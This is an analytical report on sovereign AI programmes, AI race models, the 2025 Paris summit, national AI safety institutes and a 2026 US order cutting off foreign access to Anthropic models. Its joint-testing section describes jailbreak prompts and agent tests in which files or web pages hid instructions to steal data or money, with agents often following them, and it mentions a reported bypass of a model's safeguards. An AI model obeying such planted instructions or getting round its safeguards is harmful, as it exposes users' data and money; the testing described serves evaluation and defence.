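# How sovereign AI programmes affect the AI race and international cooperation on safety

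## What sovereign AI is, and when another competitor makes a race more dangerous

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the artificial intelligence it depends on: the chips, data centres, data, skilled people and models. It grew out of digital sovereignty, the older view that governments should have authority over digital technology because so much of politics and the economy runs on it. National programmes multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) surveys the early ones, which varied widely. Taiwan put $7.4 million into adapting Meta's Llama models to Taiwanese text. Singapore budgeted about $52 million for models in eleven Southeast Asian languages, and France spent about $44 million on some 1,500 new chips for a public supercomputer near Paris.

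Governments' most common stated aim is to protect their national language and culture. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy accidentally demonstrated the problem by releasing a test model that gave China's date for National Day. Other governments want a fallback in case they lose access to foreign models, or hope to attract researchers and investment. Very few mention defence in public, though Chavez suspects it is an unstated motive.

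*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong sovereignty, where every essential input is domestic, from weak sovereignty, where trusted allies may supply some inputs. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) instead treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and proposes two ratios between 0 and 1: the domestic share of a country's AI computing power, and the domestic share of the frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) that it can use. Hardly any state would score 1. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so even the United States has only weak sovereignty.

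### Who holds the compute

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is very unevenly spread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips through customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful, partly because of export controls.

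Countries' shares of the world's computing power depend on what one counts. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a September 2026 speech in which the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan put the US share at 46% and China's at 21%. His figures cover computing capacity, which may include more than AI chips. Shares also depend on whether one counts compute by location or by owner. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a government does not control one of their data centres just by hosting it. Forecasters do not expect the middle powers (states other than the US and China with substantial wealth, talent or industry) to close the gap soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have a 15% share, Europe 5%, and the rest of the world outside the US 11%.

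National programmes could affect everyone else in four ways, and more than one can happen at once. The AI industry could fragment into blocs with their own suppliers and rules; Chatham House expects a more securitised, multipolar and probably fragmented market. Advanced capabilities could spread to more states, and to the public if a programme releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The race to build the most powerful systems could speed up, with each competitor sacrificing safety to save time. Safety work could also gain a broader base, because a country that builds models acquires people who understand them and, as Chavez argues, a stronger claim to take part when governments negotiate the rules.

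### Frazier's self-fulfilling prophecy

Frazier argues that when states pursue strong sovereignty, they produce the rivalry each of them feared. In his account, many countries had accepted weak sovereignty and relied on Nvidia's chips or open Chinese models, but US policy then gave allies reason to doubt their supplier. Late in its term, the Biden administration issued its diffusion rule, which gave 18 countries more or less free access to American chips, capped sales to most others and effectively barred 25 adversaries. The Trump administration then called for designing and manufacturing AI at home. Frazier expects allies to respond by looking for domestic substitutes.

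AI development then becomes more centralised. A government that regards AI as a security asset has reason to route development through security-cleared institutions, and the cost of chips and data centres already favours large state-backed bodies. Military projects then draw money and talent away from medicine, climate science and open-source work. Governments cooperate less, and their defensive measures become what Frazier calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

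Frazier supports some steps in this chain better than others. He documents the shift in American policy and the allies' unease, citing Canada's second thoughts about buying American fighter jets. He offers a plausible mechanism for centralisation but no measurements. He only asserts that weak sovereignty will give way to strong, that military work will crowd out civilian work, and that cooperation will shrink as more states protect themselves. He names no agreement that collapsed and no exchange of safety research that ended because of a national programme. Some of his own material counts against his argument, since most countries lack the energy or the specialists to do without foreign partners. His worry about open source is also hard to reconcile with Chavez's survey, in which the government-backed models were generally open or meant to be.

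As one remedy, Frazier proposes that governments pay a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into independent domestic endowments for health, education and climate work, while keeping full control of their own chips and data. If that would work, the harm comes from how states use their control, and strong sovereignty need not be dangerous in itself. His more ambitious proposal, however, would require states to give up some control, since they would have to share technology by default and justify withholding it.

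Clancy and Naugle describe a similar spiral but attach a condition. In their causal diagram of national AI power, an arms race may start once decision-makers focus on an adversary's *relative* strength. A state that wants to match American military AI meets that condition, but one that builds a model to keep its language in use does not. The diagram is a set of hypotheses that they have not yet simulated. Still, it helps divide Frazier's claim into two parts, that sovereign programmes may add competitors and that they may add hostility. Formal race models treat the number of competitors and the hostility between them as separate quantities.

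### A race with one winner

The standard starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety.

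A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, so *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues justify this result in only one sentence, but it follows from their payoffs.

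Everything now turns on the gap at the top, as a few cases show.

| Capabilities of the teams | Leader's lead Δ | Disaster risk, *e* = 1 | Disaster risk, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.6, 1.0 and an entrant at 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.6, 1.0 and an entrant at 1.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 1.6, 1.0 and an entrant at 2.0 | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

An entrant at 0.5 changes nothing, because the leader does not respond to competitors below 1.0. An entrant at 1.4 doubles the risk when enmity is at its maximum. Lower enmity reduces the risk wherever there is any. Frazier's worry about hostility is strongest here, because greater enmity can take two existing rivals from no risk to 40% without a new competitor.

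Adding teams looks more dangerous when the risk is averaged over random capabilities. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formula yields a disaster risk of about 42% for two teams and 67% for five. When more teams are drawn from the same range, the top two tend to be closer together. The expected gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1), or 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. But in this model a national programme affects the risk only if its capability is near the leader's. The average assumes that newcomers come from the same range as incumbents, and the distribution of compute gives little reason to think that most national programmes do.

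The risk also depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capability. With the same μ and *e*, two teams run no risk if they know nobody's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everything is public. For five teams, the risk is 60% if they know nobody's capability and 67% in the other two cases. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when teams know only their own capability, because weak teams take more risks with safety and the strongest of five is seldom weak. By the paper's formulas, five teams in this situation become safer than two at full enmity once μ passes about 7.3, where capability counts for far more than corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless advise encouraging teams to merge, an idea that returns in proposals for joint laboratories.

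### What later models change

The easiest assumption to relax is that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)], where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and 99% of the time at *m* = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In this model, publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less hard when they learn they are far apart but cut precautions sharply when they learn they are level. On balance, openness is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, so the 2013 model's warning about information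 holds only for some races.

The comforting result about distant entrants also weakens because a weak national programme may be reckless itself even if it doesn't affect the leader's decisions. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser also deploys its technology, and find that the danger grows with the loser's share of influence over safety. Each state bears the burden of its own precautions while everyone benefits, so each does too little. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up if hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. Under strong hostility, however, a wide gap between the two can mean more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants in a short stylised race chose less safety when they were behind. This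 evidence is suggestive at best, because the pattern came from exploratory analysis and the participants' unsafe choices endangered only themselves.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the outcome to be bad, because staying out would not protect them from a disaster caused by another firm.

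However, sovereign programmes may bring new money, which makes the result less clear. More resources per firm always hasten the technology's arrival, but they raise risk only when the number of competitors is above that critical number. With fewer competitors, they can reduce risk by funding more safety. An entrant's purpose also matters. UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper explains that a government project that puts safety first could make private rivals more cautious. This is the best theoretical case for a sovereign programme near the frontier, and it depends on rivals believing the commitment.

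Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that competition can produce too little entry, because a firm may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments. A government could delay for the same reason.

Rivals can restrain themselves without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's capability outruns that knowledge. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is "pacing", in which a leader that gets too far ahead of safety stops and waits, and level rivals do not rush past the safe limit. At intermediate hazard levels, either pattern can persist, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety progress favours pacing,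 while secrecy undermines it because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a large lead before the other responds.

Armstrong and colleagues took a less favourable view of information because the teams in their model choose only once. Teams that choose repeatedly can respond to each other's moves, but only if they can see them. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, although they model firms and do not discuss a third player.

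High risk does not always make firms cautious, though. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that, in a model where danger persists after firms stop advancing, a uniformly higher level of danger prolongs the race because firms have less of a future to protect. Only danger that grows with each advance holds them back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can expect a pause to end the danger because safety eventually catches up.

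Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strongly competition discourages labs from slowing down during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives more time for safety research. A lab acting alone accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving early and π the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Under a common rule for all labs, the threshold is *r*. With three labs and Gan's values, the threshold is 8.3% a month for a lab acting alone and 0.25% under a common rule.

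Three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. With two racing labs the risk would be 53%, and with four or five it would be 81%. It stops rising there because the labs already put every available chip into capability research. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, it achieves just 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

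These figures come from a scenario. The 75% is an input from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and replacing it with 25% shrinks the gap between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The scenario also gives each additional lab as much compute as the existing ones, so the step from three labs to four represents adding an equal of the leading American companies, not a typical national programme. Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Most sovereign models are open, but that does little to slow the race in this way, because the leading labs would have to publish their findings.

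### What the models leave out

These models leave out most of what a state can do, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals altogether. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats countries as the players, but each government can only pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Real governments can also cut a rival or an ally off from chips and models, as Washington did in June 2026. They can negotiate inspections, pool their laboratories, or attack one another's data centres, a possibility that Clancy and Naugle take seriously.

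The 2013 model treats enmity as a fixed number, so it can be used to study the effects of more hostility but not to test Frazier's claim that sovereignty creates it. Because the modelled race has a single finish, it also leaves out harm from a programme that trails the leaders but releases something dangerous to the public. Finally, the model treats safety as a burden each team bears alone and assumes that one team's precautions do nothing for another's. This rules out the possibility that a dozen national institutes might find flaws that the leading laboratories missed.

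## The Paris summit of 2025 and the AI safety institutes

The government institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks developed alongside a series of international summits, the first of which dealt only with safety. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within their own limits. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, also launched an international network of the institutes in Seoul, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

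### Paris changes the subject

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The day before it opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, with the largest sums coming from Emirati and Canadian investors. He also urged television viewers to download the chatbot made by Mistral, the leading French AI developer. At the summit he promised simpler rules and faster approval of data centres, and said Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI across the EU.

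US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned against heavy regulation and offered American AI as the standard for the world.

In the closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, the signatories listed wider access to AI as their first priority, then covered competition, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. They endorsed the principle that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies". They gave safety one short paragraph, in which they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. In that paragraph, the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to information integrity.

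Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain refused. Their reasons were nearly opposite. Vance made clear in his speech that Washington wanted less international regulation, while a British government spokesperson said that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

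### Displacement or a wider forum

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about misuse and about AI systems acting on their own. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the scientific report written for the summits, also thought world leaders had missed a chance to take major risks seriously. By contrast, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later said approvingly that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

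The summit's defenders thought the earlier agenda had been too narrow. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in which most developing countries are left out. Singh and Verdier, who chaired the summit's working group on governance for India and France, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group had deliberately taken "a broad lens". The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups over seven months.

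A comparison of the two lists of signatories only partly supports the defenders. Thirty-six countries signed in Paris that had not signed at Bletchley, but 21 of them were EU members, and the EU had already signed at Bletchley in its own right. The other fifteen, which include Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand, are a real but modest gain. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the safety declaration in 2023, so a forum devoted to safety had not kept developing countries away. Six Bletchley signatories are missing from the Paris list, so the wider agenda did not retain everyone either.

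India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-authored, credits Paris and New Delhi with increasing international engagement. The United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Attendance shows that more governments want a say in AI governance, though not necessarily on safety.

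### What became of the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. The renaming did little to weaken its work on the most severe risks. The institute kept its access to leading models. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and in April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, as ARY News reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

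The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and told it to serve as industry's main contact in government, to test for threats to national security, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, also renamed the institute's consortium of outside organisations and focused it on innovation and adoption.

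By November 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name probably follows from a September order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News's version of the same story (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

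The US government is still interested in testing and asks companies to share powerful new models before release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But a month after officials finalised the voluntary framework for those tests, they had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other countries can learn little from the tests if their methods and results stay secret.

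The critics are right that safety lost standing, but these changes give less support to their explanation. The sharpest turn away from safety followed a change of government in the United States, the country with the most computing power, and there is no sign that French or Indian ambitions caused it.

### The network's members and powers

The international network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network, which does the technical work, still has the same ten members, although the summits gained participants over these two years. Germany and Italy were possible members at the start but never joined, and China and India are not members.

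In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a return to the science of testing and repeatedly links that science to public trust and adoption. NIST (2026) said that the American institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

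The network's members cannot require anything of a company or of each other. In their founding mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they only "plan" to advance research and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate". The statement does not give them the power to demand a model from a developer, stop a release or make a member publish its findings. An international inspection agency for AI would need much stronger powers.

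The network can still influence how others test. Its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that independent evaluators define in advance what they are measuring, check automated graders against human judgement, and try to draw out a model's full abilities to avoid underestimating it. These methods become legally or contractually binding only through a member's own arrangements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires evaluations to be reproducible.

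The guidance is also narrow. It covers ready-made, automatically graded tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out the tests closest to the dangers discussed at Bletchley: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools), tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the members chose to begin with the tests new evaluators are likely to run first. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they planned to turn to agents next.

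### Three joint tests

Joint tests by national institutes should provide the best evidence of whether having more institutes improves safety. The first, a trial on a single Meta model in November 2024, mainly showed that small changes in method can alter results a great deal.

The second appeared on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the company Macron had just been promoting, and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested both models in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model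 to break its rules). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. The published scores do not identify the models, so nobody can use them to judge Mistral.

The third test, of agents, came out in July 2025 alongside a network meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that two models attempted tasks in nine languages involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The better model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the other in 23%. In the earlier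 test of ordinary conversation, the highest scores were about 99%.

The agents were probably not quite as unsafe as that drop suggests. For some harmless tasks, the testers also counted an agent as failing if it refused or couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English broke down in execution. Each result came from a single run on 156 tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore treat the figures as indications and the methods as the main result.

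In a separate cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking exercises. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes, but faults in the test environment appeared in 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed. UK AISI suggests in *International joint testing exercise* that institutes that compare findings can catch such faults before mistaking them for a lack of ability in the models.

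The tests offer some support for the idea of a broader base. AI models used as graders disagreed with human graders in 23 to 28% of cases on average, and the disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A laboratory that relied on automatic grading would have been misled most often in those languages, and institutes with native speakers could correct the errors. But the tests were not designed to search the newest models for dangers that their developers had missed. The United States, where most of those developers are, does not appear among the participants in the second or third test.

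Some participating members also had much less control than others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every member in all three tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya progressed from grading answers to writing ten fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. However, Japan and Australia ran their own versions of the second test, and France and South Korea ran variations of the third.

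Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Groups that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. This is a good argument for a modest sovereign programme. To check other people's frontier models, a country needs chips, staff and access that nobody can withdraw at will, but it doesn't need to build a frontier model of its own.

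### Trading access for safety

Whether governments would use such capacity for safety depends on what they want from sovereignty. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on this question in June 2026. Their summary, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, reports that debates in middle powers and emerging economies are mostly about dependence, concentrated markets and subordination to the United States or China. Shared dangers such as large cyberattacks, biological threats and out-of-control AI agents "have not been central". Even after Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, governments abroad worried less about the model's capabilities than about an American "kill switch".

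The memo draws on expert discussion and ongoing research rather than a survey of governments, so it can't show how common these priorities are. The priorities do match the Paris statement. They also complicate a bargain discussed in the memo, in which the United States would guarantee access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security.

Many governments do not trust Washington to keep such a promise. Some, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, could press for good terms, but others have little to bargain with. Even a strong position may not last, because a supplier that has been threatened once will look for alternatives. A government that regards catastrophe as remote also has little reason to value the safety half of the deal for its own sake. If cheap open models stay good enough for most purposes, governments will make even fewer commitments in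 exchange for access to the best ones. The Stanford and Carnegie organisers think priorities could change once widely available models cause serious harm across borders.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) similarly describes coordination as "close to impossible" while the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises states and companies to prepare now for the cooperation that a crisis might make possible. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026).

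Middle powers could start cooperating on safety without the United States or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for sovereign strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests, without necessarily building everything at home. That is far from the strong sovereignty Frazier fears. Britain already has its institute's work to share. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it.

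Middle powers, however, have a weak record of acting together. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, although France at first objected to the EU joining. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that siding with a framework convened by Washington remains the default for middle powers as long as they have none of their own. Working together on evaluation would cost them less than starting with chips, and the network of safety institutes gives them a forum. But the British institute tests the leading American models under agreements with the companies that make them, so the most valuable thing Britain can offer its partners depends on access it does not control.

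## Control of chips and models, and the US cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could end foreign access to the leading American models overnight. A government that wants to limit what other countries do with AI can restrict their access to chips or to finished models. The United States started with chips, which are much easier to control.

### Why chips can be controlled

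*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the first full account of compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power. Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. Because chips are physical objects, a supplier can withhold them, and anyone who knows how many a developer has can estimate its computing capacity. Training a large model is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In addition, a few companies dominate several steps of chip production.

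Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who builds it and how fast, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss proposals that include an international chip registry and a system that would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could go ahead. They also warn that controls can threaten privacy, concentrate power, and drive targeted countries to build separate supply chains.

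The chip supply chain remains concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates both fabrication and final packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an international agreement into three tasks: stopping banned work at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go only to those sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to stay feasible even if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a site or governments could halt chip production.

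Finding hidden chips is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. But its catalogue of data centres covers only large, visible sites and accounts for 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider technical feasibility but not whether governments would accept inspection.

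National programmes could make chips and models harder to control. They spread chips over more countries, each of which would have to admit inspectors, and a country that learns to make its own chips becomes a supplier that may not cooperate. But the programmes could also give more governments a means of control. A government with data centres on its territory can demand reports from the operators and send in its own officials, and it has more to offer in a negotiation about inspections than a government with none. Publicly funded sites are also easy to find, because ministers announce them.

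Where chips are made probably matters more than where they are located. Inspectors can follow a chip from TSMC's factory to any country that has joined an agreement, but they could not track chips from a second supply chain outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that secret factories cannot yet produce frontier chips, and most national programmes outside China still buy theirs from the existing suppliers. These programmes therefore do little to undermine compute governance for now, though that would change if they succeeded in producing their own chips.

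### What a national data centre could train

The time a national programme would need for a training run is roughly the number of operations in the run divided by the combined speed of the programme's chips. This estimate assumes that each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training.

| Site | Chips | Run of 10²⁶ operations | Run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
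| Smallest site that satellites reliably detect | 10,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| Jupiter, Germany's public supercomputer | 24,000 | 120 days | 3.3 years |
| A planned EU "gigafactory" | 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days |

Jupiter would need four months without other users to finish the smaller run. Leading companies were already doing larger runs by the middle of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would occupy Jupiter for 600 days and a gigafactory for 145. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the cost of staying at the frontier has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A gigafactory that opens in a few years will therefore probably be further behind than these figures suggest. In the 2013 race model, its owner would be too far behind to affect the leader's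 choices. However, a machine too small to train a frontier model can still test one or run one for many users.

The calculation is also mildly reassuring about secret sites, because a site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations. But if better algorithms achieved the same result with a tenth of the computing, the site would need only about one month.

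### What India and the UAE have built

India and the United Arab Emirates have two of the more ambitious programmes outside the leading countries. In February 2026 G42, the UAE's state-owned technology group, agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with an Emirati university and the chip company Cerebras. According to the Carnegie study *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), the UAE will pay for the machine, the chips will be American, and Indian rules will apply, including a requirement to store the data in India. Even running constantly at its rated speed of 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the supercomputer would need about 145 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

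India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.14 billion, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025), and supports domestic models and a translation platform. It is assembling more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips most used for AI, and Nvidia supplies most of its hardware, Business Today (2026) reported. Sarvam, which the government chose to build a national model, released two models in February 2026. An Indian team trained them on Indian data and anyone may use them, but training them took roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips, whose memory also came from foreign companies, according to ThePrint.

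The UAE has relied more openly on partnership. It is building a national champion, G42, while importing American infrastructure on a large scale, and its sovereign cloud is a joint effort with Microsoft. Chatham House describes this as alignment with a superpower, which gives a country advanced technology quickly but leaves it exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and that they should aim for managed interdependence. Both programmes fit that description, but their gains still have some value. India can decide who uses its computers, and nobody can take back the Sarvam models. Washington could refuse to sell the next generation of chips, but those already in Indian data centres would keep working. India could, however, lose access to a model that runs in an American data centre.

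### From chips to models

The United States tightened its controls on the export of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers, was the first of the US export controls to cover AI models. It controlled the export of the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Allies in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The administration did not replace the rule, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the export laws on which it was based remained.

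On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It told agencies to develop a way of vetting models before release, according to Fortune (2026), and ruled out any mandatory licence. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

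On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed through an American official that the order came from the Commerce Department. According to legal commentary that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Foreigners' use of software on American servers had not generally counted as an export.

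The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that no developer could prevent every bypass and that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

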